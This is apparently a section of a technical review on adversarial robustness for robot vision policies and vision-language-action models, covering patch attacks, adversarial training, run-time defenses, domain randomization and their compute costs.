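In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained networks to steer a car from camera images recorded in summer and winter. They then tested them in a simulator built from real recordings, which included autumn and night. None of the adversarially trained networks could handle the new conditions, and ordinary training gave the best driving overall.

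Training against faint changes also made networks less accurate on clean images. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues trained a network to read hand gestures for a mobile robot. When they trained it against changes of up to 2 out of 255 per pixel, accuracy on clean images fell from 98.4% to 71.9%, and misread gestures in seven real-world scenarios rose from 2 to 18. The 2022 study found a similar loss in most of its 456 models, though the largest one, trained with an improved method, kept 88.9% accuracy on clean images and reached 89.7% under attack.

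Patch training has done less harm to performance when no patch is present. OpenVLA's failure rate without a patch rose by 1.5 percentage points in Xu and colleagues' experiment and by 0.3 in Zhang and colleagues'. One reason may be that a patch leaves 95% of the image unchanged, so the network can keep using the same details there.

### When protection carries over

OpenVLA recovered almost completely under random patches, while the Atari agents collapsed under a brighter screen, although neither change was optimized. The difference lies in what the networks had trained on. The changes used to train Xu and colleagues' encoder included random patches of 50 by 50 pixels, which were among the milder ones. A brighter screen shifts every pixel the same way and looks nothing like the fine patterns that the Atari agents had learned to resist.

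Protection can also extend somewhat beyond the attacks used in training. Training on single rectangles helped against both the eyeglass-frame attack and the stop-sign attack, which used several small stickers. All of these attacks replace a small part of the image with arbitrary colors and leave the rest alone, which seems to matter more than the shape of the replaced part.

By this reasoning, a mug robot trained against stickers should cope better with a bright leaflet left on the table, but there is no particular reason to expect it to cope better with a new tablecloth or an evening lamp. Xu and colleagues did not test their encoder under changed lighting or backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues varied the camera's viewpoint and distance on the real arm but left natural clutter for future work. After retraining the encoder, an engineer would have to repeat the tests for ordinary changes, because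 the loss preserves the old features only on the images used for retraining.

### Defenses that act while the robot runs

Several defenses from late 2026 work during the task without changing the policy's weights. They are mainly meant to avoid the cost of retraining, but the failure rates of 65.8% and 96.6% after retraining are another good reason to look for alternatives.

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks for a patch by following the policy's attention. The gripper and arm attract attention too, so the program uses the robot's joint angles to locate them in the image and discounts those regions. It then tries edits on the remaining suspicious regions, such as graying them out, blurring them or filling them in from their surroundings. It scores each edit mainly by how much it reduces attention to the region, with some credit for making the policy more certain of its next action.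 The program repeats the full search every 20 control steps and keeps useful edits in memory.

RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0% to 52.9% under patches optimized for the largest action error, and from 3.3% to 53.8% under patches from Xu and colleagues' attack. The 53.8% is higher than the 34.2% Xu and colleagues got from retraining, but the tests differed, since Zhu and colleagues placed their patches only on the background. A second policy, NORA, improved much less, from 37.1% to 40.1%.

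The defense can also reduce success when there is no attack. Without a patch, average success barely changed, from 68.8% to 67.5%, but success on the Long suite fell from 50% to 30%, a difference of only four successes in 20 trials. The tests with harmless patches are more convincing because they had 60 trials per suite. With a plain gray square in view, success on the Long suite fell from 53.3% to 28.3%, and the average over all suites fell from 67.9% to 59.2%. By contrast, Xu and colleagues' retraining handled harmless patches almost perfectly but optimized ones poorly. RECLAIM also doubles the average time per decision, to about 0.55 seconds.

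In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) modify the network's internal activity instead of the image. They use a sparse autoencoder, which separates that activity into features, to find one that becomes active when a patch is in view. The program weakens that feature only while a simple detector signals an attack. The detector flagged more than 80% of the attacked images and fewer than 1% of the others.

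Weakening the feature helped only a little. When the patch appeared ten times per run, success on the Long suite rose from 26.0% to 32.4% for pi-0.5 and from 6.2% to 7.6% for SmolVLA, a smaller policy. With 500 runs per setting, the gain for SmolVLA could easily be chance. A perfect detector did no better, so the problem is the weakening itself rather than detection. Keeping the feature weakened all the time cut pi-0.5's success without a patch from 54.4% to 35.2%.

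The same experiment suggests that pi-0.5 is vulnerable to patches. A patch that Pang and colleagues computed on its parent model had barely affected it, but when Horiba and colleagues computed one on pi-0.5 itself, the model's success rate fell by half. They used a version of pi-0.5 with only one camera, which may have made it easier to attack.

A third defense detects attacks by checking whether the camera image is consistent with the robot's joint readings. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), OpenVLA's success rate under three kinds of patch attack was between 0% and 7% on each LIBERO suite, and the defense raised it to between 42% and 73%.

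Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM on patches computed in advance, and Horiba and colleagues report no attack on their combined system. An attacker who knew about RECLAIM could optimize a patch that misleads the policy without drawing much attention, and one who knew about the internal detector could add a penalty for triggering it.

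## What each approach costs in data and compute

Adversarial training can reuse existing images, but it runs the network extra times before each weight update. With domain randomization, each update takes as much compute as in ordinary training, because a randomized scene is just another image. The extra work is in building the simulator, rendering the scenes and training on more of them.

### Counting passes

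A *pass* is one forward run through the network, which gives the loss, and one backward run, which gives the gradients. If ordinary training costs $U$, the totals are roughly

$$C_{\text{random}}=F+nr+mU\qquad\qquad C_{\text{adversarial}}=(1+qK)\,U$$

For domain randomization, $F$ is the cost of building the simulator, $n$ is the number of rendered images, $r$ is the cost of rendering one, and $m$ is how many times more updates the varied scenes require. For adversarial training, $K$ is the number of attack steps and $q$ is the share of images that the inner loop attacks. The table applies the second formula to 50,000 updates.

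| Attack steps | Share of images attacked | Average passes per image | Passes for 50,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 50,000 |
| 1 | All | 2 | 100,000 |
| 10 | All | 11 | 550,000 |
| 25 | Half | 13.5 | 675,000 |
| 10 | 5% | 1.5 | 75,000 |

Xu and colleagues computed their patches in up to 50,000 rounds of one attack step each, with 16 images per batch. Their defense adds an encoder update to each round, and each update processes the images both with and without the patch, so 50,000 rounds take more than 100,000 passes.

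Rao and colleagues trained on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for 200 epochs and ran a 25-step attack on half of each batch. Each attacked image took 26 passes and each of the others took one, for an average of 13.5. Training therefore took 135 million single-image passes, compared with 10 million without the attacks.

Attacking only a few images keeps the average compute per image low. Shi and colleagues' walking controller faced its adversary 5% of the time. At that rate, ten attack steps would add an average of half a pass per image. The walking experiment doesn't show that attacking 5% of images would protect a camera-driven robot against stickers.

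### What a pass costs

An attack step takes somewhat less computation than a weight update. By a common rule of thumb, a forward run takes 1 unit of computation and a backward run takes 2, one to trace the loss back through the layers and one to work out how to change each weight. An attack step doesn't change the weights, so it takes 2 units instead of 3. With ten attack steps per weight update, training takes $(10\times2+3)/3\approx7.7$ times as much computation as ordinary training. Counting each attack step as a full weight update would overestimate this at 11 times.

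This saving disappears when only a small part of the network is trained. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so an ordinary update takes only about 2 units of compute. In its compute estimates for language models, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) counts a forward and a backward pass through the full model for every attack step, even when training changes only the LoRA matrices. LoRA training with ten attack steps per update therefore takes about 11 times as much compute as ordinary LoRA training.

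Attacking only the visual encoder saves much more compute. OpenVLA's encoder has about 600 million parameters, while its language model has about 7 billion. If the compute for each pass is proportional to the number of parameters, ten attack steps and one update on the encoder alone take $11\times0.6=6.6$ units of compute, compared with 7.6 for one ordinary update of the whole model. The attack and defense by Xu and colleagues need gradients only through the encoder.

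Zhang and colleagues used the same amount of data, but their loss also compares attention inside the language model, so gradients have to pass back through that model too. Each update should therefore need considerably more computation.

### More steps or better positions

With a fixed amount of compute, an engineer can either optimize the patch's pixels for longer or search for a more damaging position. Rao and colleagues search by trying to move the patch after every attack step, either in one random direction or in all four. Each trial move needs another forward pass, so the two versions multiply the number of passes by 2 and 5, respectively.

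The comparison of these options used 50 forward runs per attacked image. The table gives error rates in percent under an attack that also searches for the worst position.

| Patches used in training | Attack steps | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed position | 50 | 76.9 | 91.6 |
| Random positions | 50 | 35.7 | 20.0 |
| Search in one direction per step | 25 | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Search in four directions per step | 10 | 56.5 | 23.2 |

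On CIFAR-10, adding steps reduced error more than choosing better positions. Random placement with 50 steps had a lower error rate than a four-direction search with 25 steps, which used 125 forward runs and had an error rate of 45.1%. On traffic signs, searching in one direction worked best, and doubling the steps for random placement from 25 to 50 did not help.

The compute budgets were not quite equal, because a trial move needs no backward run. If a forward run and a pixel gradient each count as 1 unit, random placement used 100 units per attacked image, the one-direction search 75 and the four-direction search 60. The extra compute may explain part of random placement's lead on CIFAR-10, and it makes the one-direction search's result on traffic signs more impressive. Each result also comes from a single trained network. For the mug robot, it makes sense to start with a long search with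 stickers at random positions, then test whether a position search improves on it.

### The computing behind OpenAI's robot hand

Domain randomization can require a lot of compute. Akkaya and colleagues trained the control policy for OpenAI's cube-solving robot hand on 64 V100 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. Thirty days of training at that scale uses about 46,000 GPU-hours, and they trained the policy for several months. It accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. That total includes months of changes to the simulator, the algorithm and the network, so a second team that started with the final design might need much less.

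Most of this compute went into learning to move the fingers by trial and error under randomized physics. The control policy received positions and angles, not camera images. For the easier task of turning a block, a vision network trained in about 13 hours, while control policies took nearly 14 days, even at a quarter of the usual scale. The compute needed to train a perception model for the mug robot would be closer to that of the vision network.

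OpenAI rendered training images for the vision network on machines with one V100 GPU and eight processor cores each, and ran enough of them that training never had to wait for images. Randomization was hard to avoid because, without it, the network's error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

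Wider ranges also lengthen training. When Akkaya and colleagues trained block-turning policies from scratch, policies with wider fixed ranges learned more slowly, and automatic domain randomization reached good performance sooner than any fixed setting. Engineers can also render less. A tenth of the textures was nearly enough for the door-opening robot, and Khirodkar and Kitani's adversary roughly halved the number of images needed for a given score.

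### Replaying recorded movements

Human demonstrations are often the most expensive data for training a policy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 demonstrations for each of 11 tasks in *DexJoCo*, a benchmark for a simulated arm with a four-fingered hand. The operators wore motion-capture gloves and wrist trackers that cost about $2,300 in total.

The simulator can replay a recorded movement with different lights, table textures and camera positions chosen from 50 clear viewpoints. Each replay produces new images labeled with the correct actions. Replaying every recording ten times would turn 1,100 demonstrations into 11,000, and the only extra work would be rendering. This works because these changes don't affect where the hand should go. A recorded movement can't be reused with a higher table because it would miss the object.

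A task can still be hard to learn when varied scenes are easy to generate. Researchers trained and tested policies in two settings, one that varied only the objects' positions and one that also varied the scene's appearance. Pi-0.5 hammered in a nail in 84.7% of trials in the first setting and 17.3% in the second. Its success rate at watering a plant fell only from 88.7% to 75.3%. An engineer may therefore need more demonstrations or longer training to recover the precision the policy had when the scene's appearance was fixed.

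### Why robustness can require more examples

Adversarial training reuses images, but it may need more of them. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a simple problem with two classes of noisy images. One labeled example can be enough to classify new images accurately, but the number needed to resist an attacker can grow roughly with the square root of the number of pixels.

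Suppose each image consists of 10,000 numbers that average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5. A classifier can use a single example from the first class as its weights. On a new image from that class, its score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it almost never falls below zero.

But most of each weight is noise, and the weights' average size is about 4.1. An attacker who may shift every number by 0.5 can lower the score by

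$$0.5\times4.1\times10{,}000\approx20{,}500$$

which is more than enough to change the answer. If the classifier averages 16 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks and their average size falls to about 1.3. The same attack then removes only 6,500 from the score, and the answer stays correct. On ordinary images the errors in the weights mostly cancel out, while an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

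The extra examples are not always necessary. Schmidt and colleagues showed that in another problem, where every pixel is either black or white, a network can remove small perturbations by rounding the pixels first, and then needs no more data than an ordinary network.

More data and computation have improved robustness on real photographs, but with diminishing returns. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how resistance to faint changes to CIFAR-10 images depends on network size, the amount of training data and the quality of computer-generated training images. Their best network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points above the previous record, partly because they divided computation between network size and data more efficiently than earlier teams had.

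Their formulas predict that accuracy will level off at about 90%. The researchers estimate that human accuracy would level off near the same point, because some of the perturbed images no longer show the original object. This ceiling does not apply to a sticker placed beside a mug, because the mug is still visible.

For a VLA pretrained on large datasets, robust training can also reduce the need for new demonstrations. In the real-arm test described earlier, *RobustVLA* did better under disturbance with 25 demonstrations than ordinary pi-zero did with 100. Increasing *RobustVLA*'s demonstrations from 25 to 100 raised success only from 92.5% to 95.0%. This is consistent with Schmidt and colleagues' result because their classifier has to learn everything from its training examples.

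### Cheaper inner loops

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) avoids the $K$ extra passes by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. The pass that produces the gradient for the weights can also produce the gradient for the pixels with almost no extra computation. The method trains on each batch several times in a row so the perturbation can improve, and goes through the dataset fewer times to compensate. With eight repeats per batch, 50,000 passes cover 6,250 different batches.

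*Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) returns to a single large attack step but starts it from a random perturbation, which takes two passes per update. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way reached 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, compared with ten hours for the earlier "free" method. Part of the speedup came from lower-precision arithmetic and a faster learning-rate schedule, which also help the other methods.

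During single-step training, the network's accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to nearly zero while its accuracy under the single-step attack stays high, a problem known as *catastrophic overfitting*. The network has learned to resist only the single large step, as in Mądry and colleagues' tests. Monitoring only the single-step attack will not reveal the failure, so training needs regular checks with PGD on a few images. Later methods reduce the risk by penalizing abrupt changes in the gradient.

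Some teams working with large models use multi-step attacks sparingly. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses three steps and, by default, attacks only during the second stage of training. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) computes adversarial images for a vision-language model once, before fine-tuning begins. Attacking 3,000 images for 100 steps each took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, while the fine-tuning took about half an hour. Images computed in advance also aren't updated as the network changes during training.

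Updating only part of a model mostly saves memory. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) train only the 5% of eligible weights with the largest gradients under attack. Finding these weights takes one extra pass through the data, compared with 40 passes for training. On CIFAR-10, this gave one image classifier 2.8 points higher accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack than LoRA did, with a third fewer trained weights. It also did better than training the whole network on that classifier, but only came close on two others.

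The method doesn't change the amount of computation, because it still calculates the full gradient, but it could save a lot of memory for a vision-language-action model (VLA). Adam, a common optimizer, stores two running averages for every weight it trains. At four bytes per number, the gradients and averages take up 84 GB for 7 billion weights, but only 4.2 GB for 5% of them.

### GPU-hours for a robot policy

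Xu et al. and *RobustVLA* report the number of training updates but not GPU-hours, so the compute needed to harden a VLA has to be estimated. As a baseline, ordinary fine-tuning in *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) took 23 hours on two A100 GPUs, or 46 GPU-hours, for 60,000 updates with 64 samples each.

*RobustVLA* trains pi-zero for 30,000 updates with 32 samples each, a quarter as many samples, which would take about 11.5 GPU-hours without attacks. Each update includes one pass on clean data, then three attack steps and a training pass for the images, and the same for the actions. With up to nine passes per update, training would take about 100 GPU-hours. This estimate assumes that a pass takes the same time in both models, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

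Training against random disturbances can take a similar amount of compute to adversarial training if the robot learns by trial and error. *ROAD-VLA* (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language-action model in a simulated environment with changing visual noise. On one H100 GPU, this took 25.4 hours with a standard reinforcement learning method and 40.8 hours with the paper's new method, although neither method computes attacks.

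A defense that needs no retraining can require more computation while the robot is running. Pi-zero needs about 11 seconds of computation per LIBERO run, and *RobustVLA* leaves this nearly unchanged. BYOVLA, which repaints images instead of retraining the model, takes about 50 times as long, or more than nine minutes per run.

### Paying again after a new attack

Whenever a new attack gets through, an engineer may have to repeat the adversarial training and then all the tests. Xu and colleagues ran 6,000 simulated trials for each kind of patch. At 11 seconds per trial, that takes about 18 hours on one machine, or almost four days for five conditions. The tests also require new patches optimized against the retrained model. An attacker needs only one working patch, and making one with Xu and colleagues' settings takes 50,000 passes through the encoder, half the minimum for one round of their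 defense.

Domain randomization does not target a particular attack, so a new adversarial sticker is not by itself a reason to retrain. An engineer has to retrain when the robot's surroundings fall outside the randomized ranges, for example when the robot moves to a kitchen with colored lamps. The table compares the costs of domain randomization, worst-case adversarial training, and adversarial domain randomization.

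| Cost | Domain randomization | Adversarial training | Adversarial domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Usually needed, with rendering for every new scene | Not needed for patches pasted into existing images | Needed, with settings that the adversary can control |
| Labels | Free for object positions; policies still need correct actions | Existing labels; encoder defenses can do without them | Same as domain randomization |
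| Samples | More as the ranges widen | Existing images, but robustness may require more of them | Often fewer than with random scenes |
| Passes per update | 1 | 1 + K if every image is attacked | 1, plus a forward run on a second scene to score the adversary's choice |
| Access to gradients | Weights only | Weights and pixels, through every part of the model that the attack uses | Weights only in the basic method; image-editing versions also need pixel gradients |
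| Repeat training | When conditions leave the chosen ranges | When a new attack succeeds | When an important condition was missing from the settings |
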